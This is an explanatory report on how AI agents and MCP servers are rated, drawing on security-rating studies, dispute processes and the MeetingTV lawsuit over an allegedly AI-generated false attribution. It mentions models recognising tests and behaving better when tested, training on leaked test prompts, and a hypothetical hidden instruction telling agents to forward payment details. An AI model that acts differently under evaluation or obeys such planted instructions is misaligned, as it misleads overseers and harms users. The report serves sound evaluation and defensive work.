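A published method lets outsiders find the rater's mistakes. SpiderRating's published method, for example, contains several inconsistencies. *Methodology* still shows the old weights of 35%, 35% and 30% above the new formula. SpiderRating's *How We Score MCP Servers* also gives the old weights, followed by a different formula with 40% for security, 35% for descriptions and 25% for metadata.

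Under SpiderRating's rules, a known malicious skill always gets an F. But SpiderRating's *State of MCP Security 2026* (2026) reports 42 skills that a language model had confirmed as malicious, while its table of grades has only one F among 10,198 skills. The report also gives an F to 36% of 5,725 MCP servers, while the later post about 5,928 servers gives one to 1.7%. The re-audit accounts for only 16 of the roughly 2,000 F grades that disappeared, and the later post doesn't explain the rest. If SpiderRating had published only a letter for each server, outsiders couldn't have noticed most of these discrepancies.

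Disclosure is also fairer to the rated party and makes repairs easier. The volunteer behind the catalogue server can't contest a D, or decide what to work on first, without knowing what caused the grade. Published weights aren't enough to explain a relative grade. Bitsight announced that its new web application tests would count for 5% of the rating from 2025, but a company can't calculate its own rating from the weights because its rank depends on the findings for every other company.

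### Tests that models can learn or recognise

AI raters have a reason for secrecy that security raters don't. If a rater publishes its test prompts, they can end up in the training data of later models, even by accident, because developers collect training text from the public internet. A model may then do well on the test because it has learned those prompts, and still fail when an attacker words the request differently.

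Publishing transcripts creates the same problem. Reavis recommends that security teams read the exact transcripts of successful attacks so that they can design better defences. This helps them fix weaknesses, but a test item can't be reused once its transcript is published. Even unpublished items don't stay private for long when a model runs on its developer's machines, because the developer receives every prompt the rater sends.

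Models can also detect a test, and developers have reported signs of this in recent models. A model that behaves better under test will get too high a grade. Keeping the test items secret doesn't help if the model can identify them by their style. Raters should therefore base tests on realistic work, such as an ordinary order for varnish, given to a copy of the purchasing agent with real catalogue entries. They should also report any signs that the model detected the test.

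### What to publish and what to keep private

A rater of AI agents should publish its error rates and its full method for turning results into a grade: the criteria, weights, caps, cut-offs and treatment of missing evidence. Attackers gain little from this information. Maintainers who use it to raise their grades will mostly have to fix real problems, as long as the formula doesn't let easy improvements offset serious flaws.

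The rater should keep some test items and malware detection rules private. If it has 200 hostile prompts, for example, it could publish 50 and keep 150 private, then replace 50 of the private ones every three months and publish those it retires. The rater can also compare results on the two sets. If a new model resists 95% of the public prompts but only 70% of similar private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public set. The private prompts might also be harder, so the rater should check whether models released before the public prompts were published show the same gap.

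Private items require trust, so an outside reviewer should be able to inspect them. The reviewer would check that the items match the published criteria and that the rater used equally hard items for every developer, then recalculate a sample of grades from the raw results. RiskRubric requires scanner operators to keep these results, which makes such a review possible.

### Notice of method changes

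The large security raters now handle changes to their methods fairly well. Bitsight, for example, updates its formula every year. Customers could preview the 2026 update from April, about three months before it took effect on 16 July (Al Rashid, Hadjinicolaou and Yang, 2026, *Bitsight's Ratings Algorithm Update for 2026 Makes Risk Vectors More Impactful*).

SecurityScorecard's *What is a scoring recalibration?* describes an October 2025 change to ten issue types. SecurityScorecard reduced the six about slow patching to information only. It raised another, about unsafe checks on scripts loaded from other websites, from low to high breach risk. A company could therefore lose points without any new findings. Each company saw a banner with its projected score beforehand, and SecurityScorecard published a table of each issue type's old and new ratings.

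AI raters should copy this. Before SpiderRating changed its weights, it could have shown the volunteer that the catalogue server's grade would fall from 5.04 to 4.95. It could also have shown both grades for a few months, so that the furniture maker could tell a change in the formula from a change in the server. When AI raters need to add a test for a new kind of attack within days, they can publish the result immediately as a separate warning and include it in the grade after the notice period.

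### Public or private grades

Under the 2017 principles, security raters should not publicise individual ratings, but many AI grades are public from the start. Anyone can browse RiskRubric's core ratings for free, and SpiderRating has a public page for every server. Public grades make sense for components that anyone can download. A small business that installs a free MCP server is unlikely to pay for a rating first, so a private grade would not warn it.

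SpiderRating's *Responsible Disclosure* (2026) aims to protect users while keeping grades public. When the scanner finds a serious flaw, the grade, score and number of issues stay visible, but SpiderRating hides the flaw's description, file names and line numbers for up to 90 days while the maintainer works on a fix.

This hides little because the scanner and the server's code are both public, so an attacker can run the scan and get the details immediately. SpiderRating also sometimes notifies maintainers by opening an issue on the project's GitHub page, which anyone can read if the project is public. A rater that wants to protect users should contact maintainers privately and keep the rules that detect the most dangerous flaws out of its public scanner until the 90 days are over.

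The policy also doesn't protect a maintainer whose grade is wrong, because the letter is public throughout. TrendRadar's F came from a scanner error, and anyone who looked up the project before the correction would have had no way to know that. A rater should send the maintainer the findings behind a D or an F about two weeks before publishing the grade, unless they include confirmed malware. In that case the maintainer may be the attacker, and users need the warning immediately.

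## Testing whether the grade predicts harm

Grades may fail to predict harm even when the rater checks every finding, publishes its method and treats rated parties fairly. A company can lose points for an expired certificate that no attacker would ever use, and an MCP server can get an A because nobody tested for the attack that later succeeds. To test whether grades predict harm, someone has to record them and compare them with later incidents, as insurance brokers and academics have done with security ratings.

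### Marsh McLennan's study of Bitsight ratings

The strongest evidence comes from Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022). Marsh McLennan is an insurance broker, so it has records of its clients' claims. Bitsight supplied data on 365,000 organisations, which Marsh McLennan matched with its own cyber insurance clients. The matched sample had about 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years (one company observed for one year) between 2018 and 2021.

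Marsh McLennan took each company's rating at the start of a year and counted the attacks during that year that led to an insurance claim or notification. The overall rate was 2.35% a year. Companies with lower ratings had more incidents:

| Bitsight rating | Risk relative to the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

Because the ratings came before the incidents, an incident couldn't have lowered the rating meant to predict it. Bitsight also never saw the claims, so it couldn't pick out favourable cases.

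Marsh McLennan also found that four of the rating's components correlated more strongly with incidents than the rating itself did: how quickly a company patches serious flaws, how up to date its computers are, whether they run unwanted programs, and how up to date its phones and tablets are. Bitsight's formula gave these four relatively little weight. By this measure, a buyer would have done better to rank companies on patching speed alone. Bitsight planned to use the results in later updates and has since revised the formula, so the study covers an older version of the rating.

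### From multiples to yearly rates

The bottom band's risk was 4.8 times the top band's, but Marsh McLennan didn't publish the top band's rate, so the bottom band's exact rate is unknown. The overall rate of 2.35% is an average across the five bands, and the top band had the lowest rate, so its rate can't be above 2.35%. The bottom band's rate therefore can't be above 4.8 × 2.35%, or about 11.3%. In any given year, at least 88% of the companies with the worst ratings had no recorded incident.

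The true rate in the bottom band is probably lower still. If the top two bands each held 30% of the company-years, the third 20%, the fourth 18% and the bottom 2%, the average company would have 1.6 times the risk of a company in the top band. The rate would then be about 1.5% a year in the top band and about 7% in the bottom band.

The difference between the top two bands could easily be due to chance. Even with a rate of 2.35% in the top band, a study would need about 68,000 company-years in each band to have an 80% chance of detecting a risk only 1.1 times as high in the second band. This study had fewer than 16,000 company-years in total, so a buyer has no good reason to prefer a supplier with a rating of 780 to one with 720.

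The sample is also limited to insured clients of one broker. Insurers that write more than half of the world's cyber premiums use Bitsight's data, so they may have turned away some companies with poor ratings and kept others that had good defences a scan can't see. If so, the study understates the risk that goes with a low rating. Insurance claims also miss attacks that nobody noticed or that were too small to be worth reporting.

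Both firms had a commercial interest in a positive result. The paper advises companies to focus their discussions with insurers on the Bitsight measures it covers. Bitsight's announcement, Stone's *New Study Finds Significant Correlation Between Bitsight Analytics and Cybersecurity Incidents*, mentions the 365,000 organisations but not the 12,000 that Marsh McLennan could match. The paper and the announcement both refer to "thousands of organizations that experienced cybersecurity incidents", but a rate of 2.35% implies fewer than 400 incidents.

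Hanad and colleagues also report multiples published by the rating firms themselves. Bitsight puts the risk of a publicly disclosed breach at five times as high for companies rated 400 or below as for those rated 700 or above. SecurityScorecard gives a multiple of 13.8 for companies graded F compared with those graded A. Each firm chose which groups to compare, and more extreme groups produce larger multiples, so the higher figure doesn't show that SecurityScorecard's grades predict better. A multiple of 13.8 could mean a rise from 0.1% to 1.4% or from 1% to 13.8%, which a buyer would treat very differently.

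### What ratings add to size and industry

Large companies have more machines to attack and more data to steal, and some industries have more breaches than others. A rating could therefore appear to predict breaches only because it reflects a company's size or industry. Marsh McLennan's paper does not mention adjusting for either.

Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, tested how much the ratings add to predictions of data breaches. Using Bitsight data on 38,345 companies in healthcare, retail, and oil and gas, they trained models on some companies and tested them on others. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen company that had a breach than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

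| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Number of employees and industry | 76.5% |
| The same, plus Bitsight's scores for the company | 77.8% |
| The same, plus data on the company's suppliers | 78.8% |

Bitsight's scores improved the predictions by more than chance would explain, but only by 1.3 points over a model based on two facts anyone can look up. The improvement didn't extend to the companies the models ranked as most at risk, which a buyer would want to examine first.

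The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reached a similar conclusion from insurance claims. In its *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), revenue and industry predicted claims better than anything in Bitsight's data. The broker also compared five vendors' scores for the same companies and found them inconsistent and often weighted towards data with little predictive value. Data on infected machines, for example, did not improve predictions once the model included the other data. Marsh McLennan had found that infections correlated with incidents, but it tested each component separately. Both results can be right if infections and slow patching are signs of the same badly run network. Bitsight still gives signs of infection 27% of the weight in its rating.

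A year later, Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) covered 62,000 companies and more than 1,000 claims. As in the earlier study, the broker built its own model from Bitsight's data. The fifth of companies that the model ranked worst were 3.17 times as likely to have a claim as the fifth it ranked best, and 6.93 times as likely when the model also included facts such as revenue and industry. But the model couldn't distinguish between the other 80% of companies. Companies whose defences looked excellent from outside had about as many claims as those whose defences looked good.

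A rater of AI agents has reason to start with few grades, because an outside scan may identify the worst systems without being able to tell an A from a B. If so, two or three levels would reflect the evidence more accurately than five.

Another way to rule out size and industry is to compare the same organisation at different times. Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, did this for American hospitals between 2014 and 2019. Because a breach lowers a Bitsight rating, they replaced each hospital's ratings for the year after a breach with its last rating before the breach. When a hospital's rating was one point higher, its odds of a breach were 0.6% lower, which compounds to about 45% lower odds over 100 points.

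The direction of this result is more reliable than the probabilities in the paper. The results section gives a hospital with a rating of 400 a 38% chance of a breach each year, with a plausible range of 2.5% to 74%, while the abstract gives a range of 14% to 33% for low-rated hospitals. Neither estimate applies to hospitals in general, because Choi and Johnson deliberately built a sample in which 257 of 588 hospitals had a breach. Those 257 came from about 4,800 hospitals, so the actual rate was closer to 1% a year.

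### Breach prediction by academics

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) predicted security incidents without using a commercial rating. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network, such as misconfigured servers and addresses on spam blacklists. They trained a model on earlier incidents and tested it on later ones, using only data from before each incident. At one setting, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident and 10% of the others.

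Even the outcome data had attribution errors. When someone defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues counted the whole network of the city's hosting company, Linode, as the victim. They kept such cases because they would otherwise have had too few incidents to study.

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used Bitsight data on nearly 37,000 organisations to study botnet infections, in which an attacker takes remote control of some of an organisation's machines. Employees' file sharing had a correlation of 0.73 with infections, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Encryption errors and risky open services had correlations below 0.2. Because the study averaged everything over the same year, it didn't test whether these problems predicted later infections. Infections also count towards Bitsight's rating, so the study shows that two things a rater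 can see tend to occur together, but not that either leads to a loss.

The more recent model by Sarabi and colleagues, which uses the technologies on a company's website, had an AUC of 92.3% on a general database of incidents and 86.7% on ransomware attacks. These results look much better than those from Bitsight's scores, but a model that used only each organisation's industry reached 90.7% on the general database, because schools and universities made up so many of the reported victims. Adding the website data raised that to 94.9%. The website data helped more on ransomware, raising the AUC from 80.6% to 89.5%.

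Sarabi and colleagues avoid the word "forecast" because they visited the websites after the incidents. A company may buy security tools or rebuild its site after an attack, and the model could be detecting those changes. When they used archived copies of the pages from before the incidents, the model did worse. They attribute this to gaps in the archive, which is plausible, since the archived pages revealed far fewer technologies. But the model's ability to predict future attacks remains uncertain.

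Studies that rely on reported breaches also count some victims as non-victims, because many organisations never report their breaches. In *STRisk*, Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues (2024) tried to identify such organisations and correct their labels before training a model. A rater that does this must not use the signals behind its own grades to decide who was probably a victim, because that would bias the corrected labels towards agreeing with the grades.

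### Why most warnings are false

The model by Liu and colleagues appears accurate, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Suppose a rater had a model with the same error rates and used it on 10,000 companies with the 2.35% yearly incident rate from Marsh McLennan's study:

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 212 | 976 | 1,188 |
| No warning | 23 | 8,789 | 8,812 |
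| Total | 235 | 9,765 | 10,000 |

Only 212 of the 1,188 warnings, or about 18%, would be followed by an incident. The model would still classify about 90% of all companies correctly, but a model that produced no warnings would classify about 97.65% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare.

As with scanner flags, the share of correct warnings depends on how common the problem is. In Hu and colleagues' data, 1% of companies had a breach in the first year, and at that rate only 8% of the warnings would be right. The rate can also change quickly. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), from the association of American insurance regulators, shows that claims rose by almost 40% in 2024 while the number of policies barely changed. If the breach rate rose by 40% from 2.35%, the share of correct warnings would rise to about 23%.

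A warning that is right 18% of the time can still be useful, because it identifies companies with more than seven times the average risk, which is good reason for a buyer to ask a supplier some questions. But a buyer that dropped every supplier with a warning would drop four or five that would have had no incident that year for each one that would have. A rater should publish the yearly incident rate for each grade, so that buyers don't mistake a low grade for a prediction that the company will be breached.

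### An outcome study for AI agents

RiskRubric and SpiderRating base their grades on test results and scanner findings, which don't show how often a system later causes harm. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) compares predicted severity scores for threats to AI systems with the costs of 87 real incidents, and finds a rank correlation of 0.58. But the scores are for kinds of threat, such as data poisoning, so they can't show whether MCP servers with an A cause less harm than servers with an F.

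A study of whether the grade predicts harm would start by defining harm. For purchasing agents, it might count any payment, disclosure or deletion that the company hadn't authorised and that cost at least $500 to put right. The researchers should write the definition before they see any incidents, and count blocked attempts separately. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025), which followed several organisations over time, applied a common definition of an incident because the organisations had different reporting thresholds and monitored their systems to different degrees. Companies that run agents will differ in the same ways. One that keeps detailed logs will notice more bad payments than one that keeps none, so the researchers should also record how closely each company monitors its agents.

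Exposure is the next problem. In Gallagher Re's 2024 study, revenue and the number of internet addresses were the two strongest predictors of a claim, ahead of every security measure. Popular AI components will similarly have more incidents because more people use them. In this invented example, the researchers count the calls that agents make to catalogue servers:

| Grade | Calls | Incidents | Incidents per million calls |
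|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000,000 | 12 | 2 |
| F | 200,000 | 4 | 20 |

The servers with an A had three times as many incidents as those with an F, but a call to a server with an F was ten times as likely to end in an incident. Download counts are a poor substitute for call counts, since many people install a server and never use it. The researchers should also compare agents with similar permissions, because an agent that can release payments can do more damage than one that only reads catalogues.

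The rater must fix its grades in advance. It could deposit them with a university, along with the version of its method and the record that identifies each graded system. If the volunteer releases new code for the catalogue server on day 20, the server's old grade should count for only the first 20 days. The researchers could also run a second analysis that follows the server by name through every code change, to show how well the grade serves a user like the furniture maker, who may not notice the changes.

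Someone other than the rater should hold the incident data. Marsh McLennan and Bitsight provide a good model, since Bitsight supplied the ratings and Marsh McLennan kept the claims. Insurers could hold the data for AI agents once they have enough claims. Until then, a group of companies that run agents could report to the university every month, even when nothing went wrong, so that the researchers can tell a month without incidents from a missing report. Registry removals would be a bad outcome measure if the registry relies on the rater's own scanner. The registry would then remove skills because of their poor grades, and the grades would seem to have predicted the removals.

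The researchers should first test how well they can predict incidents from simple facts, such as an agent's type, its permissions and how much people use it. Then they should add the grade and measure how much the predictions improve for agents not used to fit the model, as Hu and colleagues did. If the improvement is tiny, the furniture maker would learn almost as much from a list of what its agent is allowed to do.

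The study also has to be large. Suppose agents with an A have a 1% chance of an incident each year and agents with an F have a 3% chance. Researchers would need to follow about 760 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To tell 1% from 1.5%, they would need about 7,700 in each group. A first study should therefore compare only the best and worst grades.

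People's reactions to a grade can change the outcome it predicts. If the furniture maker sees an F and starts approving every payment by hand, the agent may cause no harm that year. The grade would look wrong even though it helped prevent a loss. To measure how well the grades predict harm without this effect, the rater could keep some new grades private for the first few months, except where it has confirmed a serious danger.

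Researchers need a separate test to find out whether publishing grades reduces harm. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* recommends that future evaluations of its own method use either matched comparison groups or a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start receiving the intervention at different times. A rater could release its grades to a new group of companies each month, in random order, and researchers could compare incident rates between companies that had the grades and those still waiting.

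While waiting for incident data, a rater can run a quicker test. It grades a set of agents, and a separate team then attacks copies of them without knowing the grades. If attacks succeed as often against agents with an A as against agents with an F, the grades are unlikely to predict real attacks. A lower success rate against the A agents would be encouraging but wouldn't show that the grades predict losses, because real attackers choose targets and methods differently. Until a rater has outcome data, it should describe an A as a good test result and avoid calling the agent "low risk".

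## Correcting errors and hearing appeals

A company that loses a customer over a wrong grade needs the rater to change it, without waiting for a study of whether grades predict harm. The 2017 principles give every rated company the right to challenge its rating but leave the procedure to the rater.

### How a dispute with a security rater works

SecurityScorecard's 2023 guide, *Adjust your rating with a collaborative refute process*, describes how a rated company can dispute its score. The company opens a free account, claims its scorecard and looks through the findings. If an internet address or domain on the scorecard belongs to someone else, the company selects it, clicks "Remove" and fills in a form. If the address is right but the finding is wrong, it selects the finding and clicks "Resolve". Support staff review the request and any evidence within 48 hours. If they accept the request,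 the company sees a projected new score within minutes. If they refuse, they send an email explaining why, and the guide describes no further appeal.

Rated companies tell Forrester that disputes are tedious and that raters "hold all the power" over whether a rating changes. A TrustRadius review of Bitsight, *A Bit(Short)Sighted Security Rating*, called correcting a false detection "a month-long endeavor". According to the review, the company with the wrong score had to clean up Bitsight's data itself, which took a deep understanding of domain registration. This is one undated review, and the reviewer received an incentive to write it, but it fits what Forrester hears.

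SecurityScorecard's chief executive replied to such complaints in the company's post *6 Myths About Cybersecurity Ratings (and 1 Truth)*, which calls it a myth that companies have to pay to correct a rating or that ratings are too hard to challenge. Customers and non-customers use the same process and can add documents, such as compliance certificates, to their scorecards.

Both sides may be right, since the complaints aren't all about SecurityScorecard, and its 48 hours start only when a company submits its request. A company with outdated registration records may first have to get its internet provider to correct them, which could take weeks. A rater could shorten the wait by accepting other evidence, such as a hosting contract that shows when the company gave up an address.

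Free access still leaves SecurityScorecard with power over the companies it rates, because its own staff decide whether it made a mistake. How much this harms those companies is unclear. When Forrester wrote its post, it hadn't seen a customer turn down a supplier specifically because of a poor rating. But suppliers often don't learn why they lost a contract, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

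### Why a low dispute rate doesn't show accuracy

According to its *Cybersecurity trust and transparency*, SecurityScorecard publishes its dispute rate, along with live figures on how fast it responds and how often it attributes addresses and domains to the wrong company. It also looks for patterns in the corrections and spot-checks its data. All of this is worth copying, but the dispute rate can be very misleading because nobody disputes wrong findings they haven't looked at.

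Suppose a rater publishes a million findings and 100,000 of them are wrong. Only 2% of the findings belong to companies that ever look at them, so those companies see about 2,000 of the wrong ones. They dispute half of these and ignore the rest because the effect on their grade is small. The rater can then report that companies dispute only 0.1% of its findings, even though 10% are wrong. If a longer dispute form makes half of these companies give up, the dispute rate falls to 0.05% and more errors stay in the ratings.

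Setting a target for the number of corrections creates a similar problem. SecurityScorecard, for example, aims to keep corrections from users below certain thresholds. A rater can meet such a target by making fewer mistakes or by refusing more correction requests, and outsiders can't tell which it did. A rater should therefore report how many rated parties have looked at their findings, how many disputes they filed and how many succeeded, alongside the precision it measured in its hand checks.

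### MeetingTV v. Koi Security and Palo Alto Networks

A lawsuit in California shows how hard it can be to retract a published finding. The defendant, Koi Security, checks browser extensions and other software but doesn't grade companies. It publishes lists of domains that it links to attacks, and other security firms use such lists to decide what to block.

On 30 December 2025, Koi Security's *DarkSpectre* attributed three campaigns of malicious browser extensions, with 8.8 million victims, to a single Chinese group. Koi connected the campaigns by following domains their extensions shared. One extension, Twitter X Video Downloader, contacted a domain from an earlier campaign and also collected data about users' video meetings. Koi then found 17 more extensions that collected meeting data and called this campaign the Zoom Stealer.

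The report ended with a list of indicators of compromise, traces that suggest an attack. One was meetingtv.us, a domain of MeetingTV, an American start-up that offers video meetings and webinars. Koi also described Zoomcorder, MeetingTV's recording service, as legitimate but called it the operation's "public-facing front".

Other organisations quickly passed the report on. Three days later, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *DarkSpectre Browser Extension Threat Campaign* (2026) cited it, attached a file of indicators, advised recipients to block known malicious domains and asked them to forward the information to their subsidiaries and partners. The text of the advisory doesn't name MeetingTV, but it shows how a list can reach organisations its publisher has never heard of.

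MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, says Koi never contacted him before publishing its report. According to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*, he learned of the report only because security firms and internet providers started blocking his company's services. He asked several of them why before one pointed him to Koi. *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings* (Asokan, 2026) reports MeetingTV's claim that Verizon, Avast and Cloudflare were among those blocking it.

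Koi corrected the report on 12 February 2026, 44 days after publication. It removed one MeetingTV domain, explaining that the domain had appeared in code it analysed but that there was "no evidence that this domain is connected or related in any way" to the attackers. A domain can appear in an extension's code for innocent reasons, for example because the extension works on that website. Its presence was at most a sign of a possible connection, but Koi had published the domain as an indicator of an attack.

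The blocks continued after the correction. In Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*, Robertson said that there are "hundreds of lists" and that he can't tell which companies use which. Most of the security vendors he contacted either didn't reply or indicated that their business customers would expect them to keep blocking. By early June, almost four months after the correction, some vendors had changed their label for the domain from malicious to medium risk. According to Techzine, Robertson said Palo Alto Networks was still blocking MeetingTV, even though it had bought Koi in April.

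The vendors are understandably reluctant to unblock domains. Customers will blame a vendor for unblocking a domain that turns out to be dangerous, but few will notice if it keeps blocking a harmless start-up.

MeetingTV sued Koi and its four founders in federal court on 18 March and added Palo Alto Networks in May. It argues that Koi's AI system, Wings, invented the connection and that Koi published it without enough human review. MeetingTV relies heavily on one extension, Twitter X Video Downloader, which it can't find among the extension identifiers in Koi's report and believes doesn't exist. Koi's list has 18 identifiers for the Zoom Stealer, as many as the campaign had extensions, and one begins with "xtwitterdownloader". But the list doesn't name the extensions, so a reader can't be sure that this identifier belongs to Twitter X Video Downloader. MeetingTV says it repeatedly asked Koi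 for more technical information and never received it.

MeetingTV also argues that Koi published the report during acquisition talks to show off its AI platform, according to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*. MeetingTV wants a retraction, compensation and punitive damages.

Axios points out that none of MeetingTV's court filings gives direct evidence that AI produced the error. A human analyst could have made the same mistake by reading too much into a domain in the code. TechRadar's headline, *The false attributions were the direct product of Koi's unsupervised reliance*, presents the AI error as fact, although the article attributes the claim to MeetingTV. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026) records the claim as an allegation.

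In April, Koi asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that cybersecurity research is protected speech and that the report never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker. It also suggested other reasons for the blocks, including online complaints about MeetingTV and research by another security firm, Proofpoint, that had labelled it malicious. Robertson says that he and Proofpoint settled their dispute quickly.

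Palo Alto Networks filed its own motion to dismiss around the end of June. It argued that researchers need protection from defamation claims over good-faith errors on matters of public interest, and called the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging", according to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*. News coverage up to mid-July 2026 reported no ruling on the motions.

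Even if MeetingTV wins damages, the judgment won't remove its domain from lists kept by companies outside the case. A correction has to reach everyone who copied the finding, but Koi couldn't know who they all were because it put its report on a public blog. A rater of AI agents would have the same problem with a public grade. It can prepare by giving every finding an identifier, an expiry date and a web address where a program can look up the finding's current status. Anyone who copies the finding can then check whether it still holds, and the copy will eventually expire even if they don't.

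### A dispute procedure for AI components

In SecurityScorecard's post, Google Cloud's security chief, Phil Venables, observes that most organisations that are rated on anything put time and effort into managing their ratings. But many MCP servers and skills come from volunteers, who have less time for disputes than a company does. The volunteer who maintains the furniture maker's catalogue server, for example, might have one free evening every other week.

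The rater should therefore do most of the work of correcting errors. It should email the maintainer the file, line and version behind each finding, with steps to reproduce it. The maintainer should be able to dispute a finding by replying, without a fee or an account, and the rater shouldn't treat silence as agreement. Users should be able to file disputes too, since the rater can check public code no matter who complains.

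What happens next should depend on the kind of dispute:

| Dispute | Burden of proof | Time limit | If the dispute succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error ("the flaw isn't there" or "that isn't my server") | The rater must reproduce the finding on the version it graded | 7 days | The rater withdraws the finding and corrects the grade from the date it was published |
| Repaired fault ("I fixed it in version 2.5") | The maintainer identifies the repair, and the rater tests it | 14 days | The new version gets a new grade, and the old version keeps its own |
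| Disagreement over method ("popularity shouldn't count") | The maintainer gives reasons, and the rater answers them in public | 30 days | The rater changes the method for everyone, after the usual notice |

The rater has the burden of proof in disputes over factual errors because it made the claim and has the equipment to test it. A maintainer would find it much harder to prove that a flaw doesn't exist anywhere in the code.

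A rater needs to record factual errors in its ratings separately from flaws that have been repaired. If it recorded a factual error as a repair, the server's history would still show a flaw the server never had. If it deleted the record of a real flaw after the repair, people still running the old version would lose the warning.

A rater shouldn't change an agent's grade just because the maintainer disagrees with the rating method. If it made exceptions for whoever complained, the maintainers with the most time or the best lawyers would end up with the best grades. The rater can still learn from these complaints, especially if several maintainers raise the same point.

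A time limit matters only if missing it has a consequence. If the rater is late, the disputed finding should stop counting towards the grade until there is a decision. But if the rater has already confirmed malware, the warning should stay up during the dispute, and the rater should reopen a closed case only for new evidence. Otherwise, someone who publishes malicious skills could use an AI model to write thousands of plausible objections and keep the rater too busy to answer in time.

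Within a day of receiving a dispute, the rater should mark the grade on its page, for example as "F, disputed; C without this finding". The furniture maker would learn little from "disputed" alone, since many maintainers with low grades would probably file a dispute. The second grade shows how much the rating would change if the dispute succeeded.

If the maintainer disputes the rater's decision, a second reviewer from outside the scoring team should examine the case. This reviewer should see the code and the published criteria but not the first decision. A small rater with no other staff could pay a university a fixed fee per appeal, regardless of the outcome, or exchange appeals with another rater. The second reviewer's decision should be final on questions of fact but not on the method, and the rater should publish how often appeals succeed.

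### Sending out corrections

A rater that licenses its grades to registries and buyers could use the contract to require them to download a file of changes every day and update their own pages within two days. The rater should sign the file digitally, or an attacker could send out a fake correction to clear a malicious server. The file should also include lowered grades, since a buyer who relies on an old A needs to know about the change too.

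When one rater withdraws a finding, any rater that copied it should withdraw it too. A rater that reached the same conclusion with its own scanner should check again, because the correction itself could be a mistake.

The rater should also keep a public log of disputes, with the dates, the kind of dispute, the decision and the reason for it. Some evidence has to stay private. If the accounting-software firm shows a reviewer the payment server's code to prove that it has installed a fix, the log should record only that the reviewer saw the proof.

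### A dispute over the catalogue server

Suppose a rater gives the catalogue server an F for containing a hidden instruction for agents to forward payment details. The text is in the code, but only in a fake catalogue entry that the volunteer uses to test how the server handles hostile input. The server never loads that file in normal use. A reviewer at the rater saw the text and marked the finding as confirmed without checking how the file was used.

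The rater emails the volunteer two weeks before publishing the grade, but the volunteer misses the message. After publication, a registry hides the server, a security firm copies the finding to its blocklist, and the furniture maker disconnects the server from its purchasing agent.

On day 0, an employee of the furniture maker asks the volunteer what is going on. The volunteer finds the rater's email and replies, "That text is in a test file. The server never loads it." The rater records a dispute over a factual error.

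**Day 1.** The rater changes its page to "F, disputed; C without this finding" and includes the change in its daily file. The registry keeps the server hidden because the rater had confirmed that the instruction was malicious. This is unfair to the volunteer, but the registry can't yet tell this case from one in which an attacker is lying.

On day 4, someone on the scoring team searches the code, finds the text again and rejects the dispute. The volunteer appeals that evening, pointing out that nobody has shown that the text reaches an agent.

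**Day 9.** The second reviewer, who works at a university, installs the exact version that the rater graded. The reviewer requests the server's tool definitions, runs 200 catalogue searches and doesn't find the text in any of the replies. The server could still send the instruction only in response to a particular search, so the reviewer also traces which parts of the code open the file. Only the test program opens it, and that program doesn't run in normal use. The reviewer marks the finding as "ruled out".

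**Day 10.** The rater corrects the grade to a C and sends out this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Number 48213, hidden instruction |
| Component | Catalogue server, version 2.4, with the hash of the code |
| Old status | Confirmed, grade F |
| New status | Ruled out, grade C |
| Applies from | The date the F was published |
| Reason | The text is in a test file that the server never loads |
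| What to do | Withdraw copies of finding 48213 and remove any blocks based on it |

The registry's software reads the record and shows the server again that night. The furniture maker checks that its copy has the same hash and reconnects it.

On day 12, the volunteer hears from another user that the security firm is still blocking the server. The firm never signed up to receive the rater's corrections, so the rater writes to it and quotes the finding's number. The firm removes the block five days later.

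On day 20, the scoring team finishes checking the 60 other servers it marked down for suspicious text in test files. It finds the same mistake in 11 cases and corrects them without waiting for complaints. The scanner still checks test files, because attackers would hide instructions there if it skipped them. From now on, findings in test files stay at "possible" until someone checks whether the server loads the file.

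On day 24, the rater confirms that the registry and the security firm both show the new status, and closes the dispute. The rater records in the log that the first two reviews were wrong and that the correction took ten days. If another company's software still blocks the server, the volunteer can send that company a link to the log entry.

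## Paying for ratings and separating them from other business

The rater had to pay for an outside review and a recheck of 60 other servers after the dispute over the catalogue server, and neither brought in any money. Someone has to fund this kind of work, and anyone who might do so would prefer some grades to others.

| Who pays | Example | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the grade | A bank that checks its suppliers | Wide coverage based on thin evidence, and alarming findings that justify the subscription |
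| Rated parties | A developer that wants a grade for its agent | Grades that are too high |
| Insurers | A company that prices cyber policies | Neglect of harm that the policies don't cover |
| Governments | A ministry that funds public testing | Gentle treatment of favoured domestic companies |
| Donors | A foundation worried about AI | Criteria that reflect the donors' views |

Users have the best reason to want accurate grades, because they lose money when a grade misleads them. But they will pay only if they can't see the grade for free. A rater that publishes its grades, as many AI raters do, needs another source of income.

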